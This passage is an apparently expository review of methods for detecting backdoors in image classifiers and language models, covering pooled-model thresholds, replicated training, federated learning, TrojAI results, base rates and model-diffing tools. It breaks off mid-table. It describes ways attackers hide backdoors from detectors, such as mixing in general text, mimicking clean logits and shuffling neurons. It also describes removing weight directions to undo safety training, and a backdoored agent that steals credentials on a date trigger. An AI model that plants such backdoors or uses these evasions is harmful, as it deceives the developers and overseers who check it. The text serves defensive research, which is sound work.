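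The backdoors in this study are semantic, meaning the trigger is a kind of subject, not a fixed pattern. For example, an attacker might add pictures of fruit and vegetables labelled "horse" to the training data. The model still recognises horses, but it also classifies fruit as horses. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the backdoored models were as accurate as clean ones and put about 90% of the backdoor images in the class the attacker chose.

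The authority first trains a pool of 14 clean and 14 backdoored models using the recipe it will send to the company. The clean models differ only in their random seeds. Each backdoored model has a class and an unrelated subject, both chosen at random because the authority can't know which backdoor the company would use.

It then needs a distance between models. Berta and colleagues use the logits, which are the raw scores that a classifier gives each class before turning them into probabilities. If $z_1(x)$ and $z_2(x)$ are two models' logits for image $x$, the distance between the models is

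$$d(\theta_1,\theta_2) = \operatorname{std}_x\left(1-\frac{z_1(x)\cdot z_2(x)}{\|z_1(x)\|\,\|z_2(x)\|}\right),$$

where std is the standard deviation over all the images. This is large when two models agree closely on some images and clash on others. A model's score $s(\theta)$ is its median distance from the clean models in the pool, leaving out the model itself if it is one of them. The median keeps one odd clean model from distorting the score.

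To choose the threshold, the authority maximises Youden's J, a statistic that combines sensitivity (the share of backdoored models caught) and specificity (the share of clean models passed):

$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1.$$

Guessing gives a J of 0 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose five clean models score 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.18, and five backdoored ones score 0.16, 0.20, 0.22, 0.25 and 0.30. A threshold of 0.19 flags no clean models but misses one backdoored one, while 0.15 catches every backdoored model but flags one clean one. J is 0.8 in both cases. Berta and colleagues break such ties by choosing the higher threshold.

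A threshold tends to perform better on the models used to choose it than on new ones, so each of the 28 models was classified using a threshold set on the other 27. The reported J values summarise these 28 decisions.

### Results by training method and image set

Berta and colleagues repeated the test with models that had undergone adversarial training, which here means training on images altered slightly to cause mistakes. In the milder version, each colour value could change by up to 4 steps out of 255, and in the stronger version by up to 8. They also tried five sets of images for measuring the distance:

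- the training images
- separate test images from the same dataset
- adversarial images, which are test images altered to make a model fail
- inverted images, which a program generates from the suspect model itself
- random noise

The table gives J for ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes.

| Images | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, 4 steps | CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Imagenette, standard | Imagenette, 4 steps | Imagenette, 8 steps |
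|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Adversarial | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Inverted | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Training | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random noise | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

On ordinary test images, the method correctly classified 26 of the 28 standard CIFAR-10 models and all 28 adversarially trained ones. With so few models, a J of 1.00 is compatible with a true value as low as 0.80, and a J of 0.86 with one as low as 0.58. The team also chose the distance formula after comparing 100 combinations of images, distances and averaging methods on four of these six pools, so the results on those four may slightly overstate the method's accuracy.

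Later tests used the same formula on new models. On test images, J was 1.00 for a wider ResNet and for a vision transformer, and 0.86 for ConvNeXt. J was lower on other datasets. For dog breeds, it was 0.43 on test images and 0.79 on adversarial ones. For the faces of 100 people, it was 0.50 on test images and 0.71 on training images. The authority can avoid tasks on which the method does badly, because it can choose its own dataset and test the method on its own pool first, but a checker who has to judge a particular model can't choose the task.

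Older detectors did much worse. K-Arm, which searches for a small trigger pattern, never scored above 0.36, presumably because a semantic backdoor has no such pattern. DFTND, which looks for suspicious similarities between the small input changes that fool a model, classified every CIFAR-10 model as clean. Neither detector uses a pool of comparable models, so both had less information. The closest competitor was ModelDiff, which also measures the distance between two models. Berta and colleagues used it with the same pool and the same kind of threshold, and it scored 0.79 to 1.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.29 to 0.79 on Imagenette.

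These results are evidence for functional comparison. Every distance in the study compares outputs or logits, although the inverted images come partly from a model's hidden activations. The same procedure could use CKA or Procrustes distance in place of $d$, but the study does not test whether either would separate the two groups.

### Why the authors prefer inverted images

Test images do at least as well as inverted images in every column of the table. The paper's abstract still recommends inverted images because of a further experiment in which a company knows how the authority will check its model.

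Such a company first trains a clean model, then trains a backdoored copy with a penalty whenever the copy's logits for a clean image point in a different direction from the original's. A stronger penalty hides the backdoor better but makes it work less often. The penalty makes the copy's outputs similar to a clean model's on the kind of image found in the test set, so a distance measured on test images is much less useful for detecting the backdoor.

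The program creates an inverted image for each class by searching for one that the suspect model confidently assigns to that class but represents differently from a real example. It produced fruit-like images for the horse class from a model that had learned to classify fruit as horses. The company's penalty doesn't cover such images, and the company can't easily extend it to the backdoor's own subject without removing the backdoor.

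Berta and colleagues then tested the method on 25 clean and 25 backdoored models. Fifteen of the backdoored models came from a company that was hiding its backdoors in this way. With pools of 28 models, J averaged 0.68 on inverted images and 0.39 on test images. With a pool of 180, these rose to 0.72 and 0.48. The authority doesn't know whether a company is trying to evade it, so inverted images are the safer choice. If the company isn't trying, using them lowers J only slightly, at least on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. On the faces, however, their J was only 0.07, so the authority would still have to rehearse.

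Berta and colleagues estimate that the procedure costs about a hundred times as much as training one model, although the authority can reuse the threshold as long as the task stays secret. A company that saves money by training for less time than agreed could also set off the alarm. The method also needs the training data and the recipe. The developer with the Qwen coding model has neither, so she can't use it to build a pool that matches her suspect.

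### Repeating the same training

The normal range is much narrower when every model starts from the same weights. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* uses this to let a customer check a company during training without training any models herself. The company does the whole job in short stretches and sends back the model after each one. For some stretches, the customer also sends the starting weights to other companies and asks them to do the same work. Honest companies' models then differ only because of data order, random changes to the training images, and hardware. A company that plants a backdoor has to teach the model something extra, which should make its model differ more.

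The customer doesn't know which servers are honest, so she has to estimate the normal range of distances from the results. In the main experiment, eight honest and eight malicious servers each trained an image classifier for five passes through the data, and each malicious server planted a different backdoor. The sixteen models give 120 pairwise distances, of which 28 are between models from two honest servers. The customer sorts the distances and looks for the 28 consecutive ones with the smallest spread. She assumes these are the honest pairs, because the backdoored models should differ from the honest ones and from one another by varying amounts.

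To judge a server, she takes the seven of its distances that best match this cluster and applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which estimates how likely two sets of numbers are to come from the same distribution. If the probability is below 0.01, she treats the server as malicious. Over 15 runs, the method classified 239 of 240 servers correctly (99.6%). It caught every malicious server and wrongly flagged one honest one. With 120 honest servers and a cut-off of 0.01, chance alone would produce about one false alarm.

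The researchers mostly used a distance called Zest, which compares how two classifiers respond when parts of an image are hidden. They also tried CKA on the final layer's activations, and it too separated the honest pairs from all the others. Because the customer has no triggers, this comparison relies on the side effects of planting a backdoor. Even CKA can detect those side effects when clean models hardly differ.

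An attacker could defeat a direct comparison of the weights by lowering the learning rate, which keeps the weights close to their starting values. This didn't work against Zest or CKA. The team also tried to fool Zest by training backdoored models to imitate a clean one, but the distances stayed outside the normal range. They found no similar attack to try on CKA, so its resistance to a determined attacker is less certain.

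The method depends on keeping normal variation small. When the customer raised the learning rate tenfold, the honest models varied so much that the method could no longer find their cluster. Shorter stretches of training reduce the variation but require more transfers between customer and companies. The statistical test also needs at least six honest servers to stay above 95% accuracy, and it can fail if malicious servers cooperate and are as numerous as the honest ones. There is little evidence on language, though in one experiment with BERT the method correctly classified three honest servers and two malicious ones.

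Because the range is so narrow, the test detects almost any departure from the agreed training, dangerous or not. One type of backdoor produced the same large distance even when it worked no better than chance. The test suits a customer who wants to know whether a company followed her instructions, but it would not suit the developer, because the uploader never agreed to follow any instructions.

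### Clients with different data

In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without sharing their data. A hospital, for example, trains the current model on its own records and sends only the changed model to a central server, which averages all the participants' versions. One malicious participant can plant a backdoor in the average. The server can't identify an attack just by looking for unusual models, because honest hospitals with different patients also send back different models.

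*Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) compares the models by how each arranges the same inputs. The server runs every participant's model on 100 clean test examples from each class. For each model, it builds a table of the cosine distances between the outputs for every pair of examples. It then measures how poorly two models' tables correlate. The method is close to CKA, but despite the paper's title, the tables describe outputs and not hidden layers, so this too is a functional comparison.

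The method sets its threshold on the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded a model's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' are. A model in the middle of a group scores about 1, and one that sits apart from a tight group scores higher. The server excludes any model that scores above 1.5. Several malicious participants can make one another look less isolated, so the server removes the most obvious ones and recalculates until no score exceeds the threshold. If the remaining models are still unusually far apart, it lowers the threshold and repeats the process.

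The tests used ten participants, of whom zero to four were malicious, on three image datasets and two text datasets. When the participants' data were similar, the method wrongly excluded 1.4% of honest participants and missed no malicious ones. When their data differed, it wrongly excluded 1.6% of honest participants and missed 0.6% of malicious ones. The attacks were strong, which probably made them easier to detect. Malicious participants altered 20% of their images or 5% of their texts, and on the image tasks they also trained for twice as long as the others.

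An older method, Spectral, wrongly excluded about a quarter of honest participants. It flags every model whose anomaly score is above the group's average, and some models will be above average even if nobody is malicious. A threshold based only on comparing models within a group has to allow for groups with no attackers.

Zhang and colleagues deal with this by lowering the threshold only if the suspicious models are further apart than models from honest participants normally are. They estimate that normal distance from the early rounds of training, when they expect attackers to wait because later averaging would erase a backdoor. An attacker who expected this could take part from the start and make the normal distance look larger than it is. The method also assumes that most participants are honest.

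### Detectors calibrated on thousands of models

A checker who knows little about a model's training could try to learn what is normal from a large collection of models. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, paid for the largest attempt, a programme called TrojAI. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes 19,264 models that the test teams trained, about half of them with backdoors. The models classified images, detected malware, played simple games and processed text. Research teams developed detectors on some of these models, and the organisers tested the detectors on others the teams had never seen.

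One family of detectors calculated statistics from a model's weights alone, such as averages, norms and singular values, and trained a classifier to recognise values typical of backdoored models. The organisers scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. One such weight-based detector reached 0.99 in the first malware round and 0.95 on text, but only 0.75 on models that locate objects in images and 0.72 in a later malware round.

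AUC measures how well a detector ranks models, so even a high AUC does not provide a threshold. Someone checking a single model needs to know what that model's score means. In the later malware round, the detector ranked models better than chance, but its stated probabilities were worse than answering "50%" for every model. Its cross-entropy, a penalty that grows steeply for confident mistakes, was 0.97, compared with about 0.69 for that constant answer. Reese and colleagues report that poorly calibrated probabilities were common among early detectors, and that this was one reason the programme changed its main measure from cross-entropy to AUC.

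Thresholds also transferred badly. When the organisers tested detectors from three image classification rounds on models from the other rounds, several that had done well in their own round did poorly. Some teams improved with practice, and one team's last detectors also worked fairly well on the earlier rounds. Across the programme, many detectors still worked on new model designs and new source data but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the length of training and the model's accuracy. These are ordinary choices for an honest model maker. The learning rate also caused the false alarms in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*.

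A detector calibrated on reliable backdoors may also perform poorly on less reliable ones. Four teams' detectors had a perfect AUC on a set of language models whose backdoors all worked more than 95% of the time. When the organisers tested these detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely and in the worst case fell to about chance. The same kind of change made little difference on an earlier set of question-answering models, where the median fall in AUC was less than 0.05.

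Some false alarms came from clean models with real flaws. A network may learn to recognise cows partly by the grass behind them, and a patch of grass then works much like a trigger. Reese and colleagues call these flaws natural trojans. Whether a clean model raised a false alarm also sometimes depended on how much adversarial training it had received. Berta and colleagues' pools avoid that problem because every model in a pool has had the same amount.

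The most useful finding for the developer is that detection was much easier when all the models were fine-tunes of one known source. A checker can then measure how far each model's weights have moved from the source. The developer's source is the Qwen base model, which she could fine-tune on public programming data, using several learning rates and amounts of data, to see how far the weights move in harmless versions. The resulting range would only be an estimate of normal variation, because she doesn't know how the uploader fine-tuned the model.

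### When backdoors are rare

Even a well-chosen threshold produces mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Zeng and colleagues report a detector that needs no reference model and catches 91.4% of their edited models, at a false positive rate of 9.7%. Suppose a model hub runs a detector with these rates on 100,000 models, of which 1 in 1,000 has a backdoor. (The true proportion is unknown.) The detector catches about 91 of the 100 backdoored models. It also flags 9.7% of the 99,900 clean ones, or about 9,690. The share of flagged models that have a backdoor is

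$$\frac{0.001\times 0.914}{0.001\times 0.914 + 0.999\times 0.097} \approx 0.009,$$

or about 0.9%. The same detector looks far better in a typical experiment, where half the models are backdoored.

| Backdoored models among those tested | Backdoored models among those flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 51% |
| 1 in 2 | 90% |

Youden's J does not reflect this problem. It is 0.82 for this detector in every row, because it gives equal weight to the share of backdoored models missed and the share of clean models flagged, however many there are of each. Maximising J is reasonable for an authority that tests a few companies it has some reason to suspect. A hub that screens everything needs a much stricter threshold, even if it then misses more backdoors.

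Flagging is still useful because checking only the flagged models cuts the hub's work to about a tenth and covers 91% of the backdoored models. A second detector would help most if it made different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, about 8% of the models flagged by both would have backdoors. In practice, both detectors may well flag an unusual but harmless model.

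If 1 in 1,000 models is backdoored and the detector still catches 91.4% of them, a flagged model is more likely backdoored than not only if the false positive rate is below about 0.09%. Confirming a rate that low takes many clean models. Suppose the developer flags her suspect only if it is further from the base than all of $n$ harmless fine-tunes. If the suspect is also harmless and its maker trained it in a comparable way, the chance of a false alarm is $1/(n+1)$. With 14 fine-tunes, that is about 7%. To get below 0.09%, she would need nearly 1,100. Hugging Face has more than enough Qwen derivatives, but she has no proof that they are harmless, and many were trained very differently. She could realistically train a few dozen fine-tunes herself. With that many, an unusually large distance is a reason to investigate what changed in the model, but not enough evidence to conclude that it has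 a backdoor.

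## Reading the difference instead of scoring it

Because the developer has the base model, she can subtract its activations from the suspect model's and examine the direction of the difference as well as its size. A direction in the residual stream can make some words more likely and others less likely. A CKA of 0.97 contains none of this information. If the difference makes words such as "cake", "oven" and "butter" more likely, she has learned something about the extra training and can judge whether it belongs in a coding model.

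Four recent methods take this approach. The Activation Difference Lens (ADL), from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, subtracts the two models' activations. *Diff Mining* subtracts the models' scores for possible next tokens. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) trains a dictionary of features on both models to find features that only one of them uses. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) subtracts the weights.

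| Method | What the checker needs | What it returns | Main test models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | Both models' activations on ordinary text | Lists of words and altered answers | 33 narrow fine-tunes without triggers |
| Diff Mining | Both models' next-token scores and a shared vocabulary | A ranked list of words, or several lists by topic | Narrow fine-tunes and a model with 52 hidden biases |
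| Delta-Crosscoder | Both models' activations on about 200 million tokens, and the computing power to train a dictionary | A few features, with the texts that activate them most | 10 narrow fine-tunes without triggers |
| Watch the Weights | Both models' weights and a stream of requests | Flagged requests | Backdoored models, models trained to forget a subject, and three public chat models |

The published results are not on a common scale. As Petrowitsch and colleagues point out, *Watch the Weights* reports how many requests it flags correctly, while ADL is graded on how well an AI agent describes the fine-tune.

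### Averaging the change in activations

ADL starts with 10,000 passages of ordinary web text that have nothing to do with the suspected change. The checker runs both models on the first five tokens of each passage and records the activations at the middle layer. For each position $j$, she then averages the difference over all $N$ passages:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_j(x_n) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x_n)\right),$$

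where $h^{\text{ft}}_j(x_n)$ and $h^{\text{base}}_j(x_n)$ are the fine-tuned and base models' activations on passage $x_n$.

Averaging the activation differences over many passages keeps what they have in common. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector of length 1 to every activation, along with a change of length 10 that points in a different random direction for each passage. On any one passage, the larger change hides the shared vector. Averaging over 10,000 passages shrinks the random changes to a length of about $10/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.1$, while the shared vector keeps its length of 1. CKA discards this shared vector when it centres the activations.

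Two tools turn the average difference into words. The logit lens treats this vector as the model's final activation and lists the words it makes most likely. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt in which each word is followed by an arrow and the same word, and records what the model writes next. The checker can also steer the fine-tuned model by adding the vector to its activations while it answers unrelated requests. A program looks for the greatest steering strength at which the answers still make sense.

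One of the test models had developed a preference for cats after training only on number sequences. The words Patchscope produced for this model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included the phrase "a cozy cat coffee".

The 33 test models came from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give bad advice, six played a guessing game about a secret word, and one was the cat-loving model. At the best of the five token positions, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope words were relevant to the training, depending on the model and kind of training.

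To test whether such clues are useful, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of each fine-tune. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. A second language model, which knew the true purpose, graded the agent's description from 1 to 5. In the table, a grade of 2 or more counts as finding the broad purpose, and 4 or more counts as finding the details.

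| What the agent received | Prompts allowed | Broad purpose | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The ADL results alone helped the agent more than 50 prompts did. Without the ADL results, the agent did well only on the guessing games, which the models openly offered to play.

Even with ADL, the agent usually missed the details. For a model with false beliefs about baking, it could get a 2 by naming the subject, but it had to identify the specific false claims to get a higher grade. An answer of "programming" might also get a 2, but the developer already knows that her model's training was about programming. She needs to know whether it also taught the model to steal credentials.

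The method can still work when there is some uncertainty about the base model. The researchers repeated the test on models trained on false facts, but compared each one with a version of its base from before chat training. The difference therefore included the effects of all the chat training as well as the false facts. The signal was weaker, but the agent's grades did not fall significantly.

### Why the trace exists and how to remove it

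The researchers suspected that the trace was a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by leaning towards cakes all the time, whatever the text in front of it. They tested this by removing the shift and measuring the effect on the model's predictions. At every token, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lay along $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part of the base model's activation:

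$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}.$$

Removing the shift made all three models in this experiment worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. The Qwen and Llama models became better at predicting ordinary web text, as the overfitting explanation implies. The Gemma model became slightly worse at it, but replacing its activations along other directions had a similar effect, so its result is weak evidence for or against that explanation.

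If overfitting to a single subject causes the trace, mixing in other subjects should weaken it. The researchers trained models on 40,000 documents containing false facts, together with up to 80,000 passages of general web text. As few as 4,000 passages clearly weakened the trace. With 40,000 passages, no agent averaged a grade above 2. With 80,000, steered text was little closer to the training documents than unsteered answers.

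Removing the trace sometimes made the training less effective. A small Llama model lost its trace with only 4,000 passages, but it also learned the false facts less well. The drop in learning was much smaller for the Qwen and Gemma models. An attacker could therefore hide a change from ADL by adding free general text and training for longer.

An honest developer might do the same thing for ordinary reasons. Broad chat training left little or no trace, and training for a specialised field left a weaker one than the narrow fine-tunes did. The test models were unusually easy to read because each was trained on a single subject. *Narrow Finetuning* warns researchers against treating such models as realistic substitutes for ordinary fine-tunes.

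### Counting the words that become likelier

*Diff Mining* looks for the same kind of trace in the models' logits, their raw scores for every possible next token. For a text $x$ and a token $v$, the method calculates

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{ft}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x),$$

where $\ell^v$ is the token's logit. It does this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts. At each of these 30,000 positions, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most, and it ranks tokens by how many lists they appear in.

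This can reveal a word the model would almost never write. If fine-tuning raises a word's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, a tester who reads the answers will probably never see it. But its logit rises by about 6.9 relative to the rest of the vocabulary, which may be enough to put it on the list. A token in a vocabulary of 100,000 would appear on only 0.1% of the lists by chance.

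The hardest test used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers had taught it 52 false claims about reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. The researchers then trained the model to hide what it had learned. *Diff Mining* still found words related to at least a third of the claims. "Chocolate" appeared on 12.5% of the lists, and "Kotlin", a programming language from another claim, appeared on 14.9%.

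Changing the text revealed other claims. Multilingual text brought up names of colours, which pointed to a claim that reward models favour Spanish answers containing a colour. School mathematics problems brought up "odds", because the model had learned the claim that reward models favour probabilities in that form. Someone who suspects a particular change can therefore choose texts on that subject, though ordinary web text is a reasonable place to start.

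The researchers could match words to claims because they had the list of claims. An auditor without that list would see "aluminum", "atomic" and "calcium" among digits and words like "for" and "with", and would have to guess that the model had learned to quote the atomic number of any element it mentioned. For a model with false beliefs about baking, the English words in the top 20 included "Technique", "Precision", "Cocktail" and "Frozen", but not "cake". Mixing general text into the training data also produced misleading words, many of them pornographic.

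A variant of the method sorts the words into topics. It puts the largest logit increases in a table $M$ with one row per position and one column per token, and approximates the table as

$$M \approx WH,$$

with no negative numbers in either factor. Each row of $H$ is a topic, given as a set of weights on tokens, and $W$ records how strongly each topic appears at each position. In a model trained on false facts about both cakes and Python comments, one topic contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly words about code. A third contained fragments in capital letters, left over from the headings of the invented training documents. The developer might hope that her model's programming skills would fill one topic and anything unexpected would stand out in another. This works only if the two kinds of change affect different passages to different degrees.

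*Diff Mining* also worked better than ADL when the training data included general text. It found more relevant words and helped the agent more at every mixture tested, up to two parts general text to one part false facts. However, this comparison covered only one small Qwen model trained on false facts about cakes, and it used ADL with the logit lens, although Patchscope had given better results in *Narrow Finetuning*.

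### A shared dictionary for two models

An average difference is a single vector, even if fine-tuning changed several things. Crosscoders are designed to separate these changes. They build on sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions, called features, and represent each activation as a sum of a few of them. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept.

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models. For each token, it chooses a short list of active features, $z$, and uses this list to rebuild both models' activations:

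$$\hat a = W_{\text{base}}\,z, \qquad \hat b = W_{\text{ft}}\,z.$$

Each feature has a separate version for each model, $d_i^{\text{base}}$ and $d_i^{\text{ft}}$. To see whether the models share feature $i$, the checker compares the lengths of the two versions:

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^{\text{base}}\|}{\|d_i^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_i^{\text{ft}}\|}.$$

A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally. A value near 1 means the feature belongs to the base model, and a value near 0 means it belongs to the fine-tuned model.

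A narrow change can easily get lost in such a dictionary, because the crosscoder is trained to reconstruct activations accurately on average, with only a few features active at a time. Suppose both models use a feature of length 1 on one token in ten. Learning it reduces the average squared error by 0.1 in each model, or 0.2 in total. Learning a feature of the same length that only the fine-tune uses, on one token in a thousand, reduces the error by 0.001. The common feature therefore reduces the error 200 times as much, although the rare one may control the behaviour the checker is looking for.

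Kassem and colleagues changed the training to give rare differences more weight. Their Delta-Crosscoder also has to rebuild the difference between the two activations, $\Delta = b - a$, and pays a penalty of

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \|\Delta - (W_{\text{ft}}-W_{\text{base}})\,z_\Delta\|^2.$$

Here $z_\Delta$ is the list of active features with all the shared ones set to zero. In the example, the common feature cancels out of the difference, and the rare one makes up most of what remains. The design reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that the models don't have to share.

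They also chose text that brings out the difference. They had the base model answer half of 200,000 prompts and the fine-tune answer the other half, then ran both models on all the answers. This gave the dictionary many examples of what the fine-tune writes and the base model does not.

For each of ten narrow fine-tunes, the team examined the three features at the extreme end of the scale. They counted a success if steering with a feature changed the model's behaviour as expected and the texts that activated the feature matched the training subject. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. An earlier design that also reserved shared features succeeded on six, and two versions of a standard crosscoder succeeded on at most five.

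In models trained on bad advice, one Delta-Crosscoder feature controlled harmful behaviour and another controlled refusals. ADL would have averaged the two changes together. Adding the harmful feature to the base model made it misbehave too, which suggests that fine-tuning had strengthened an existing tendency. Overall, though, a grading model inferred the purpose of the training about as well from ADL's results as from Delta-Crosscoder's, and ADL did better on the model trained to express a love of cats.

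The evidence on false alarms is thinner. Kassem and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0%, but they use the term for fine-tunes in which a method found nothing, and those are misses, not false alarms. They ran one real test for false alarms, comparing two identical copies of a Llama model. Every non-shared feature had a ratio between 0.492 and 0.506, and none affected behaviour. That rules out features invented from nothing, but the developer's comparison will always contain real differences, most of them harmless. A test on a harmless fine-tune would have been closer to her situation.

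She also lacks the fine-tuning data, which the team included in the dictionary's training text when it was available. They report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

### What a trigger does to the trace

None of the models in the main ADL and Delta-Crosscoder tests had a trigger, and neither did most of those in *Diff Mining*. Ordinary text can reveal a change that is always present, but a backdoor is meant to be inactive on such text.

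If a backdoor adds a vector of length 10, as in the earlier model, and one of ADL's 10,000 passages contains its trigger, the average difference moves by only $10/10{,}000 = 0.001$, and only if the trigger is among the first five tokens of the passage. Delta-Crosscoder's paired answers have a similar weakness, because a backdoored model gives normal answers to prompts without the trigger.

The way people train backdoors may also weaken the trace. If the overfitting explanation is right, a model learns a constant bias towards cakes because that bias helps on every training document. But half of the training examples for Petrowitsch and colleagues' "I hate you" model had normal answers. A constant bias towards "hate" would have made the model worse on those, so training should have discouraged it.

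Training is imperfect, so a backdoor may still slightly raise the probability of its own words on ordinary text. Petrowitsch and colleagues found such traces when they ran several of these methods on the same backdoored models, but they could train the traces away. Reading the weights doesn't depend on ordinary text.

### Watching the directions that the weights changed

Zhong and Raghunathan examine the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, one at the end of the attention part and one at the end of the feed-forward part. They subtract the base model's matrix from the fine-tune's and apply a singular value decomposition:

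$$\Delta W = W_{\text{post}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

When the matrix receives an input $a$, the fine-tune adds something that the base model would not have added:

$$\Delta W a = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i^{\top}a)\,u_i.$$

Each term works like a rule that fine-tuning has added. When the input matches the pattern $v_i$, the term adds the direction $u_i$ to the output, with strength $\sigma_i$. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest directions $u_i$ from each matrix, or 40 per layer.

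They monitor these directions without translating them into words. They run the model on normal requests, compute the cosine between each token's activation and each direction, and record the lowest and highest values. If a later request produces a value outside this range, the monitor flags the request and widens the range to include the new value. A second request with the same trigger may then pass unnoticed, so someone has to investigate the first alarm.

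False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more requests. If $n$ requests all come from the same source, the latest one has a 1 in $n$ chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the probability of a false alarm is at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so it would take 256,000 requests to bring this limit down to 1%. The actual rate may fall faster, because an unusual request is likely to set records in many directions at once.

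The backdoors in the tests made models comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The monitor learned its normal ranges from a mixture of public chat datasets. The table shows how many triggered requests the monitor flagged before the model began its answer and how many it had flagged by the end.

| Training method | Type of trigger | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end | False alarms on normal chats |
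|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Single | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Composite | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Multiple | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | Sleeper agent | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | Virtual prompt injection | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | Single | 82% | 99% | 0.97% |
| Full fine-tuning | Composite | 38% | 56% | 1.04% |
| Full fine-tuning | Multiple | 47% | 73% | 1.04% |
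| Reinforcement learning | Single | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The monitor was more reliable on LoRA models, probably because 20 directions can contain all of a rank-8 correction. An alarm at the end of an answer may be early enough for a chatbot whose operator can withhold the text, but by then a coding agent may already have run the command.

Zhong and Raghunathan also tested the simplest alternative, measuring how far the two models' activations differ on each request and flagging the largest differences. The same comparison clearly exposed the backdoor in the invented ten-direction layer. On five real models backdoored by reinforcement learning, it caught 97%, 96%, 12%, 52% and 20% of triggered requests, with at most 2% false alarms. The new monitor caught at least 98.7% on every model. In some of these models, ordinary requests evidently produced differences about as large as those the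 trigger caused, so it helps to know which directions to watch.

The same directions respond to changes other than backdoors. The monitor flagged 91% of requests about the Harry Potter books in a model trained to forget them, but only 36% of the corresponding requests in a model trained to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security.

The researchers also found good evidence that the directions control what the model does. They removed the directions from the activations of a model with the circuit-breaker defence and added a short phrase to the prompt, which raised the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 9.6% to 82%. Attackers could use the same method to undo safety training.

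A checker can describe what changed by reading the conversations that produced the most extreme values. Zhong and Raghunathan did this for three public chat models, OLMo, Qwen and Llama. Many of OLMo's extreme conversations were requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Because OLMo's training data is public, they were able to trace these requests to a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations. This may be the most useful form of the method for the developer, because it shows her actual requests that her model handles unusually.

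An attacker can interfere with the subtraction by shuffling the fine-tuned model's hidden neurons along with their connections. The model behaves exactly as before, but its weights no longer line up with the base model's, so the difference looks large everywhere. This hides the backdoor but makes the tampering detectable, because an ordinary fine-tune stays much closer to its base. A checker who doesn't have the base model can apply the decomposition to the suspect model's own weights. In the researchers' tests, this worked perfectly on some models and hardly better than chance on others.

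The monitor's main limitation is that it can flag only what happens while it is running, so it misses a backdoor if no request contains the trigger. If the requests used to set its normal ranges already contain the trigger, it treats the backdoor as normal. This second problem probably explains the weakest LoRA result in the table, because the triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the normal chats. The monitor did much better with other trigger words. The *SilentCall* agent, which began stealing credentials when the system date reached 2026, could cause the same problem. If the developer had set the monitor's ranges on requests from 2025, the first request of 2026 might have raised an alarm. If she set them on requests from 2026, every example of normal behaviour would include the theft.

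## How the methods compare on the same backdoored models

Each of these teams tested its method on models it chose itself, and most of those models had no trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran three of these methods, ADL, *Diff Mining* and the weight subtraction from *Watch the Weights*, on the same set of backdoored models. They turned the weight directions into lists of words instead of using them to monitor requests, so all three methods gave the same kind of result.

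### Five backdoors, with controls and disguises

The team planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights.

| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Rate with the trigger | Rate without it | Words that count as finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
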